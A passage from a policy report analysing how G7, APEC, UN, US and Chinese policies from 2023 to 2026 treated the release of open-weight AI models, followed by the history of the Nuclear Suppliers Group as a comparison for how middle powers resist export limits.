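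Swiss officials have also stressed international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants developing countries to take part in AI and wants its governance to work in practice. Switzerland may have some sympathy for open models, since several people consulted on the summit counted open-source work among the country's strengths, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026).

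The announced priorities do not include thresholds or the publication of weights, but other governments could raise them. By 20 November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the September call on frontier models, and 17 states had endorsed the new Paris declaration, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN secretary-general has proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, which his technology envoy describes as neither a treaty nor regulation. Switzerland is planning public consultations and preparatory events before the summit, so supporters of a limit on release have until June to put a proposal in writing.

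## The G7 and APEC statements on open AI in 2026

The Paris and New Delhi declarations each gave open AI a sentence or two. In May 2026 the G7 published a full document about it, and in July ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) endorsed open-source models on condition that they are secure. Neither text limits what a developer may publish, and there is no public sign that anyone proposed a limit. Both could still affect later negotiations. The G7 agreed on names for different degrees of openness, but these don't indicate how dangerous a model is. APEC's security condition could cover danger, but the ministers did not define the condition.

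### Four categories of openness

G7 digital and technology ministers approved the *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026, during France's presidency. They wanted to stop developers from calling very different products "open" and to discourage "open washing", or presenting a model as more open than it is. The Vision is a "non-binding reference" that leaves national and international rules unchanged, including duties under the EU's AI Act.

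The ministers treat openness as a spectrum that depends on at least five things: restrictions on use, the weights, the code for running the model, the code for training it, and the training data. They sort models into four categories, from most to least open.

| Category | Licence | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Published | Published | All published |
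| Open Source AI | Open source | Published | Published | Published, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; a detailed description replaces the missing part |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Published | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial activity | Published | Not required | Not required |

Suppose a developer has a small translation model and a frontier model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer publishes the weights and the code for running both models under the same open-source licence, both are Open Weights AI. Also publishing the frontier model's training code and data would move it to the top category without making it any safer. If the developer instead added a licence clause forbidding work on weapons, the model would move to the bottom category,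 because the clause restricts use.

The typology is a sensible way to classify openness, since a ban on certain uses does make a model less open, but it is a poor way to classify danger. Anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs the weights, the code to run them and some computing power, and in all four categories the developer has published the weights and the code. A limit on dangerous releases would have to distinguish published weights from unpublished ones, but the typology has no category for closed models or for models whose weights go only to vetted researchers.

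Özcan and colleagues propose different tiers, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how openly a developer should release a model. They found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision. The Vision does not provide one, because its categories apply only after a developer has decided what to publish. But the ministers left their list of elements open-ended, so a later version could add test results or the strength of a model's safeguards.

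### The sentences on risk

Two sentences in the Vision deal with risk. In the first, the ministers accept that any judgement of openness has to consider security flaws, supply chain risks and "dual-use concerns", which arise when a technology has both peaceful and harmful applications. This comes close to setting a condition on openness, but the ministers did not decide who should make the assessment or what should follow from a bad result.

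In the second, they write that future work would be needed to scope the potential risks of "AI that is not fully open", such as malicious use and problems of accountability and oversight. Read literally, the phrase covers closed models as well as models with published weights but secret training data. Models in the top category are fully open, so they seem to fall outside the proposed work, although their weights are as easy to misuse as any others. The sentence directly follows a list of the benefits of open-weight models and begins "At the same time", so the drafters probably had open-weight models in mind. They set no deadline for the work and assigned it to nobody.

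No public account identifies who asked for either sentence. All seven members and the EU took part in the Paris meeting, along with invited countries including Brazil, India and Kenya, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). A delegation may have added the first sentence to an existing draft, because it repeats praise for openness from the sentence before and uses the British spelling "recognising", while the rest of the document uses "recognize". The spelling is weak evidence that the delegation was not American, but it doesn't show which other delegation it was, since EU officials and many others use British spelling. An editor could also have introduced it. The reference to supply chains would suit any government worried about relying on Chinese models, including the American one.

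Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* describes the energy use of AI as a key sticking point with the United States at the meeting. The G7's main ministerial declaration, adopted the same day, is consistent with this. Two of its phrases about energy still contain stray square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not yet agreed on. The Vision's glossary has a similar leftover. It says a description of training data "must should include" certain details, so someone apparently changed how demanding that requirement was. The sentences on risk have no such marks. This is only weak evidence that they caused little disagreement, because a careful editor would have removed any marks.

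### The Open Source Initiative's part

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, helped write the Vision. OSI says that it worked with the G7 for three months, that its staff joined the negotiations online and in Paris, and that its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented the result to the ministers. O'Brien called the Vision the first document of its kind written with so much direct engagement between governments and the open-source community.

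This was unusual access for an organisation that exists to defend the interests of open-source communities. Its influence shows in the finished text. The first principle recognises the "central role" of these communities in shaping what openness means, and an open-source licence separates the top three categories from the bottom one. But the governments set a stricter rule on training data than OSI's own definition of open-source AI does, letting a developer withhold the data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

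OSI's account mentions no proposal to limit the publication of weights. OSI would have been well placed to resist such a limit and would have had good reason to tell its members if it had defeated one, so an undisclosed dispute over release is less likely. However, OSI may have kept confidences, and governments may have discussed the subject without it.

France used its G7 presidency to get the other six members, including the United States, to endorse the benefits of openness. The ministers' declaration gives "particular emphasis" to supporting AI openness and thanks OSI and the OECD for their expertise. This is the best evidence so far of a middle power promoting open models by controlling an agenda. It is not evidence that France kept other subjects off the agenda, because it could promote openness without doing so.

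The ministers' declaration also largely separates openness from danger. It discusses misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons under secure AI, and openness under economic growth. On openness, the ministers want more clarity "in the management of possible risks", mainly because ambiguity could undermine trust and slow adoption. They also planned talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare, involving the OECD and members of an international network for evaluating advanced AI. Those talks could do more than the four categories to support a limit on release, since governments need comparable measures of danger to set a shared threshold.

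### Evian and the models that were switched off

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Their statement on growth, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), does not mention open models or the Vision. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the technology's opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber expert group to share information and identify good practice. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts nine declarations from the summit and notes that the leaders' texts also left out the Hiroshima process, whose reporting framework ministers had just praised.

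Access to closed American models had become more urgent after 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds and the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. European leaders asked Washington to share its latest models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as calling it a "mutual interest" that people and companies could safely use the best ones. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), a Reuters report in Internazionale. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners",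 either countries or companies, use the restricted models to improve their cyber defences.

The shutdown was a strong argument for open weights, because no government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. In public, though, the European leaders responded mainly by asking for access. They were willing to discuss a trusted-partner scheme, which is a form of restricted access, as long as they would be among the partners. Bitter reports that the heads of AI companies from every G7 member attended the working session, and sees this as a sign that the other members also wanted to depend less on the United States. But independence and access to the strongest models were both higher on the leaders' agenda than the right to publish weights.

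### "Strong security assurance"

APEC's 21 member economies include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, and they adopt texts by consensus. China hosted APEC in 2026, and its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, chaired the digital ministers' meeting in Chengdu on 23 July. The meeting produced the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026).

In paragraph 15 the ministers note the important role of "trusted open-source approaches". They encourage governments to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. They do not explain what would count as assurance.

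In software, security assurance usually means evidence that a product resists attack and works as its maker describes. For an open-weight model, a developer might show that the downloaded files are genuine, check them for hidden backdoors, and fix flaws in the code that comes with them. Even after these steps, the model could still help someone build a weapon.

A government could also read the phrase more broadly, as requiring evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after hostile fine-tuning. Some frontier models might not meet that standard. The words "and deployment" would be even harder to satisfy, because a developer cannot vouch for a model running on someone else's computer. The hospital or bank that installs the model would have to provide that part of the assurance.

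The narrower reading fits the rest of the statement better. The ministers acknowledge deliberate misuse of AI alongside data breaches and online scams, but they don't mention biological weapons or loss of control. The phrase "models and projects" also covers ordinary software, and tests for dangerous capabilities would not apply to that.

On either reading, the condition concerns which models governments should support. A health ministry funding an open model, for example, could demand test results before paying. A developer that refused would lose the money but could still publish the weights. The ministers also acknowledged that APEC members take different approaches to AI policy, so each government can decide how much evidence to ask for.

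Nobody has publicly said who wanted the condition. The sentence appears word for word in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), from a forum on AI held in Chengdu the next day. China's internet regulator hosted that forum, while the industry ministry had hosted the first meeting. The second statement keeps only the conditional sentence, omitting the praise for open-source approaches and the call to work with open-source communities. The sentence may have been a compromise, since negotiators often reuse hard-won wording to avoid reopening the debate, but they also reuse wording to save time.

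The United States, Japan and Canada are likely candidates for having requested the condition. All three had agreed two months earlier to the G7 sentence about security vulnerabilities and supply chains, in talks that did not include China. They might not have wanted to endorse open-source models without reservation at a meeting chaired by China, which supplies so many of them. But Chinese officials could have put the condition in the first draft, knowing that Chinese developers could claim to meet it. Without a draft or a delegate's account, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

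The Chengdu ministers' condition named a quality that a model should have, though vaguely, whereas those in the Paris and New Delhi declarations named none and left each government to decide when openness was acceptable.

### The United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has produced no negotiated text on openness. Its mandate includes the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models, which the UN grouped with bridging the gap between rich and poor countries, separately from safety. At the meeting, Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI institute and sits on the UN's scientific panel, recommended open-source AI as a way for developing countries to meet local needs, according to a report for China's state news agency, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026).

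Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN's outline of it lists four areas of emerging agreement: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions open models or limits on release. Because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, an omission from it is even weaker evidence about governments' objections than an omission from a negotiated declaration.

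The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments may not make limits on release a priority. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

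### What a later limit could take from these texts

Neither the G7 nor APEC had a limit on releasing models, so their texts did not weaken one. The G7 Vision could still weaken later rules if a government used its categories to write exemptions. Its Open Weights AI category is close to what the EU requires for its open-source exemption, but the EU does not exempt the most powerful models. If a government exempted everything in the G7 category, including the most powerful models, a developer could avoid safety duties by publishing its most dangerous model.

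It is harder to judge whether the texts make a future limit less likely. The G7 ministers linked open-weight models to economic growth and "strategic digital autonomy", and opponents of a limit can now quote them. They also used their one dedicated document to address labels rather than which models were too dangerous to publish. But they recorded dual-use concerns and called for more work on risk, which supporters of a limit can quote. The Vision also did not stop France from hosting the November 2026 talks, where developers acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards.

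The G7's vocabulary could help a future agreement avoid a drafting problem in the Seoul commitments, which left "deploy" undefined and gave companies some room to argue that publishing weights was not deployment. The agreement could define release as making weights available under any of the four categories, so that a developer could not avoid the rule by adding a restrictive licence and claiming that its model was not open.

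The agreement would still need a way to measure danger, which the Vision lacks. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that interested countries develop shared terminology and comparable risk classifications by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The G7's planned talks on risk assessment could also help, but the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have the most say over whether the talks continue.

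## US and Chinese policy on open weights

Middle powers can be blamed for the lack of limits on publishing weights only if the United States or China wanted such limits. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed any to other countries between 2023 and early December 2026, though both wanted some kind of control. The United States tried to control unpublished weights, later restricted some of the strongest closed models, and considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. China encouraged open weights throughout this period, but in October 2026 it drafted export rules that might give officials a say in whether a Chinese company can publish a powerful model.

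### 2024: Washington decides to wait

In its 2023 agreement with seven companies, the White House let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. At the Bletchley summit that year, China's vice-minister of technology called for more open-source AI. The Biden administration was still undecided about open weights, and an executive order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models whose weights are widely available.

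NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out the three policies NTIA considered: restrict open weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept or promote openness. In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA chose the second. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

The accompanying fact sheet from NTIA (2024) describes three steps for the monitoring. The government would first collect evidence, including indicators for specific risks. It would then choose thresholds for those indicators that would signal a possible change in policy. If a model or a trend crossed a threshold, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling the physical materials needed for a biological weapon. The plan left the decision on whether to have a release provision for later. Ministers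 in Seoul had promised something similar two months earlier.

In *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA also said that rival states could build American open weights into military and intelligence systems and so get around the controls on advanced chips. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as allied economies that actively support open models, and expected cooperation on these models to deepen those relationships.

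This is the clearest sign that middle powers' support for open weights mattered in Washington. It was one of several benefits, along with wider use of American technology and more influence over global norms, and the recommendation was based mainly on the lack of evidence of harm. If the allies influenced the decision at all, it was because Washington wanted to please them. None is reported to have objected to a proposed limit.

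### January 2025: a licence for secret weights only

Days before President Biden left office, another part of the Commerce Department issued the first American export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) worked as follows:

1. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.
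2. Companies based in 18 allied economies, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, could receive such weights without a licence if they met security requirements. For most other recipients, officials would normally refuse.
3. The control also covered closed models trained in other countries on chips made with American technology.
4. Published weights were exempt. So were the weights of any closed model less capable than the best open one.

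An American developer would have needed a licence to store the weights of a new model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a Brazilian company's data centre, and it would probably not have got one. If it had posted the same weights on a public website, anyone in Brazil, China or Iran could have downloaded them without a licence.

This exemption seems inconsistent with the Bureau's own reasons for the control. Officials argued that weights are easy to copy, that a single leak would be hard to contain, and that a terrorist group with the weights could have the model's full capabilities permanently. These concerns apply at least as strongly to published weights. Officials defended the exemption on the grounds that no open model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks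 "for now". Each reason depended on the state of the technology in January 2025, and the Bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks.

The exemption for weaker closed models follows from the same reasoning, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a more capable one. But under this exemption, each stronger open model released by a company in any country would have loosened the control on closed models.

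This provision, like Action 6 of the G7 code, was about keeping model weights secure. The Bureau described the exemption for published weights as its general practice, and there is no public evidence that a foreign government had to ask for it.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Foreign governments may well have complained, but they had more cause to dislike the rule's limits on chips, which capped what many countries could buy, than its control on a few sets of unpublished weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports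 that the US government had not replaced the control on weights by August 2026.

### July 2025: open models as an export

The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 for reasons unrelated to open models, and its AI Action Plan endorsed open models that July. According to the passage quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create a supportive environment for developers who do so.

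The motive was competition with China. FedScoop (2025) reported that the drafters thought open models could become global standards in business and research and so had "geostrategic value". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) presumed that Washington wanted other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. Middle powers were the intended customers, and a limit on publishing American weights would have left more of them using models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

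Some officials wanted to act against Chinese open models at the same time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a licence;
- an official security advisory to discourage the use of their models;
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
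- rules against Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

According to this account, which relies on anonymous sources, officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four measures. The measures would have restricted who in the United States could use a Chinese model, but none would have regulated the release of models. A bank in Nairobi or a laboratory in Lyon could have kept downloading them.

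### July 2026: the argument over Kimi K3

The idea returned in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. By then, some of the officials who had resisted restrictions had left the White House. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, complained that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

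On 24 July more than 250 companies and organisations published a letter opposing the prohibition of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They asked for protections against demonstrated harms and warned against "premature restrictions".

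The signatories had different interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta publishes weights. Google and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models but also publish smaller open ones. Anthropic did not sign. Mistral and Cohere signed, as did Black Forest Labs, SAP and Siemens from Germany and Sakana AI from Japan, so companies from middle powers also lobbied Washington against limits on open models. They were a small minority in a campaign of mostly American companies, and the argument they signed was about American leadership. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) described the campaign as an appeal by American technology giants.

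The White House had already taken a similar position that week. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table" for companies that did this covertly and on a large scale. The threat was aimed at theft, so it would not cover a Chinese company that trained a dangerous model honestly and published it.

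*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026), a proposal from outside government, came closer to a release provision. It called for testing all models, including Chinese open ones, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that passed onto the American market. The rule would have governed sales only in the United States, so developers could still have posted a failed model on a website abroad.

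### August 2026: the review that left out open models

By then the administration had become much stricter with closed models. The order that made Anthropic shut down two models in June was an export-control directive from the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. A government that would not let Anthropic serve a model to paying customers would have been very unlikely to let it publish the weights. But these orders and requests covered only particular models, and the administration did not turn them into a rule on publishing weights.

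President Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary review in which the government and trusted partners could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials would use a secret threshold for offensive and defensive cyber capabilities to decide which models qualified. The order also ruled out interpreting the scheme as mandatory licensing.

On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to more than ten companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. 高 reports that officials told the companies they would not test open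 models for the time being. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that such models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

Several newsrooms reported the exemption, but they may have relied on some of the same anonymous sources. The public could not check the text because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the framework's release. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

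Leaving open models out of a pre-release review is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because nobody can reverse an open release. A better defence is that American open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and testers have limited time. The administration could still have reviewed open models early, under a scheme with no power to stop their release, but it declined. Its reasons seem to have been domestic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration appeared to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

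### Why Beijing backs open weights

Xi Jinping gave open weights his most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," he said, as translated in Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This was the first of four views he presented on international AI development. In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

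Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Chinese officials can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that they considered the risks acceptable.

Cheung and Wang explain what China gains from releasing models openly. Its companies have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had 5 per cent of American computing power and was two years behind. Open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them. It also gives China influence in developing countries, where one Chinese legal scholar expects adopters of the models to also accept Chinese technical standards. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run the models offline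 on sensitive data.

An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason why Chinese officials are calm about open weights. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in ways that threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is weaker for a model that a criminal group could run on rented servers.

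### Signs of limits in China

Chinese experts have proposed stricter rules than any in the G7 or summit texts. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. In principle, developers would not open-source the most sensitive technology. Huang Li, another scholar, proposed banning the publication of any weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

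Huang's proposal is a release provision in the strict sense, with a risk threshold. It is one scholar's opinion, although a major state research fund supported the work. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to ordinary readers, which is stronger evidence of official interest. The Ministry of Commerce had also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

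On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

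The effect on open weights depends on whether publishing a model's weights for the first time counts as an export. A Chinese company would not need a licence to help an Indonesian customer install Kimi K3, because the weights have been public since July. A new model on the restricted list would not yet be public. If posting its weights for anyone to download counts as an export, the developer would need a licence first. By contrast, the American rule of January 2025 exempted models whose weights had been published.

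A simplified licence would limit release only if officials could refuse to grant it, and it may instead be a formality that they grant in a day. The draft is not final. For now, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Moonshot's next model shows how much Beijing still allowed. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results on a hacking test:

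| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Its predecessor | 33% |

The removal made the model worse at something customers pay for, and users cannot undo it by switching off the model's refusals. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. In July, British and American government testers had rated Kimi K3's cyber capabilities well below those of other frontier models, but that finding is little reassurance about K3.1 Pro.

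Moonshot almost certainly planned the removal before the export draft appeared, because the draft came only a week before the announcement. There is no public sign that officials ordered the removal. The weights became public on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot had to register the release. Officials did not prevent it, although the draft was almost three weeks old by then.

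### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A limit on release would have been a natural subject for the US and Chinese governments in late 2026, since their companies train the strongest models. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

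Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent added that humans would always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included this promise.

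None of the reported results concerns open weights. The guardrails could include a limit on publishing them, but nobody has said they do. The incident channel could carry a warning about a model that criminals had downloaded, but by then the weights would already be public. No middle power took part in either summit, so if the two presidents avoided the subject, they did so for their own reasons.

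### Whether there was anything to block

| Period | What the United States sought | What China sought | Release provision that a middle power could have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Security for unpublished weights; monitoring of open ones | Wider access to open-source AI | None known |
| 2025 | Licences for exporting closed weights, dropped in May; more American open models | Continued open releases | None known |
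| January to August 2026 | Restrictions on some closed models; a voluntary review without open ones; action over copying by Chinese companies | Open source combined with control; tiers under discussion | None known |
| September to early December 2026 | A dialogue with China, an incident channel and unspecified guardrails | The same talks; draft export controls | None known internationally; China's draft may limit some first releases, but other governments have no vote on it |

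The US government is unlikely to have wanted an international limit on open weights and kept quiet because it expected allies such as France to refuse. It could have restricted American developers without French consent, but in 2024, 2025 and 2026 it chose each time not to restrict the weights they had published. The Chinese government also left its developers' published weights unrestricted until at least October 2026.

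Open models released abroad can weaken the case for a limit at home, even if no diplomat objects to one. A government may hesitate to restrict its own companies because people could get similar models elsewhere, and NTIA pointed out that a country acting alone would have to block foreign websites. But the foreign models that worried Washington in 2025 and 2026 were Chinese, and Kimi K3 would still have been available to download if France had given up open weights entirely.

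## How nuclear and missile supplier groups dealt with reluctant states

No government is known to have proposed an international limit on publishing weights, so examples of a large power pressing for limits while a middle-sized supplier resists have to come from other fields, such as nuclear and missile exports. In both of these, the United States organised a supplier group, in which states able to supply a dangerous technology agree on common limits to its transfer. France joined the nuclear group on terms it had largely set, and the group did not adopt the strictest proposed rule until 1992. The founders of the missile group left out the Soviet Union and China and bargained with them later. Both approaches restrained some sales, but they would work less well for weights.

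### Why Washington needed France

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive using Canadian and American technology. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), Canada had supplied a research reactor without safeguards, which are inspections meant to show that a buyer is not making weapons.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required safeguards on exports of nuclear equipment and material, but did not specifically cover technology such as designs and know-how. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore common rules if France could undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). By December 1974, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting of suppliers. West Germany would attend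 only if all the key suppliers did, including France. Japan had not replied.

French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and then finding themselves isolated in it. In April 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later. French officials predicted that the result would be the least common denominator, and the American diplomat George Vest acknowledged that this was "the nature of such activities".

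### The rule France kept out

The main dispute was over full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. A country might buy a reactor and also build its own plant to extract plutonium. If safeguards cover only the reactor and the material it produces, the country can keep inspectors out of the plant as long as it processes only fuel from other sources there. Under full-scope safeguards, it must open both to inspection to get the reactor.

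Canada pushed hard for the full-scope rule in September 1975. France considered it "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", according to the archive's summary of a memorandum by Vest (1975), *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting*. Stewart found in British files that, before the meeting, officials believed four of the seven governments supported the rule and two more would accept it if France did, so if they were right, agreement among the seven depended on France.

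These records answer the four questions that the AI texts leave open. Canada and others proposed a rule, France opposed it, the guidelines omitted it, and everyone else would probably have agreed to it if France had. But the records were secret for decades, and the French nuclear files remain closed. Governments could hold similar evidence about the AI summits that no one outside government has seen.

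West Germany's position is less clear. The British count implies that in 1975 it would at least have followed France. *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023) summarises a British report on the November 1976 meeting, which describes France as the only opponent at the previous meeting. Yet the archive's summary of the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977) lists both countries as opposed in September 1977. West Germany may have hardened its position, or it may earlier have left France to object. It had a large nuclear deal with Brazil to protect, and it was uneasy about an American plan to suspend exports of the most sensitive technology.

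The suppliers completed their first guidelines in November 1975. Buyers had to accept safeguards on listed items, protect the material and promise not to make nuclear explosives. The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards or cover dual-use industrial goods. Suppliers promised only "restraint" in selling technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running any such plants they sold, but other governments objected and the suppliers weakened this to a non-binding provision.

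Even these weak guidelines came with a change in French behaviour. Elliott and Marcum, two officials reporting to the White House in 1976, wrote that the talks had made France and West Germany more alert to the spread of nuclear weapons. France had reportedly decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology and drop a planned sale to South Korea. It also agreed to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. The talks were not solely responsible, because Washington was also pressing France and West Germany directly, which *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) calls a partial success.

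### The years without meetings

After September 1977 the full group did not meet until March 1991. Stewart mainly blames France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards, but the Carter administration had also turned its attention to reprocessing and started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later described the study to Stewart as a way of putting the issue off.

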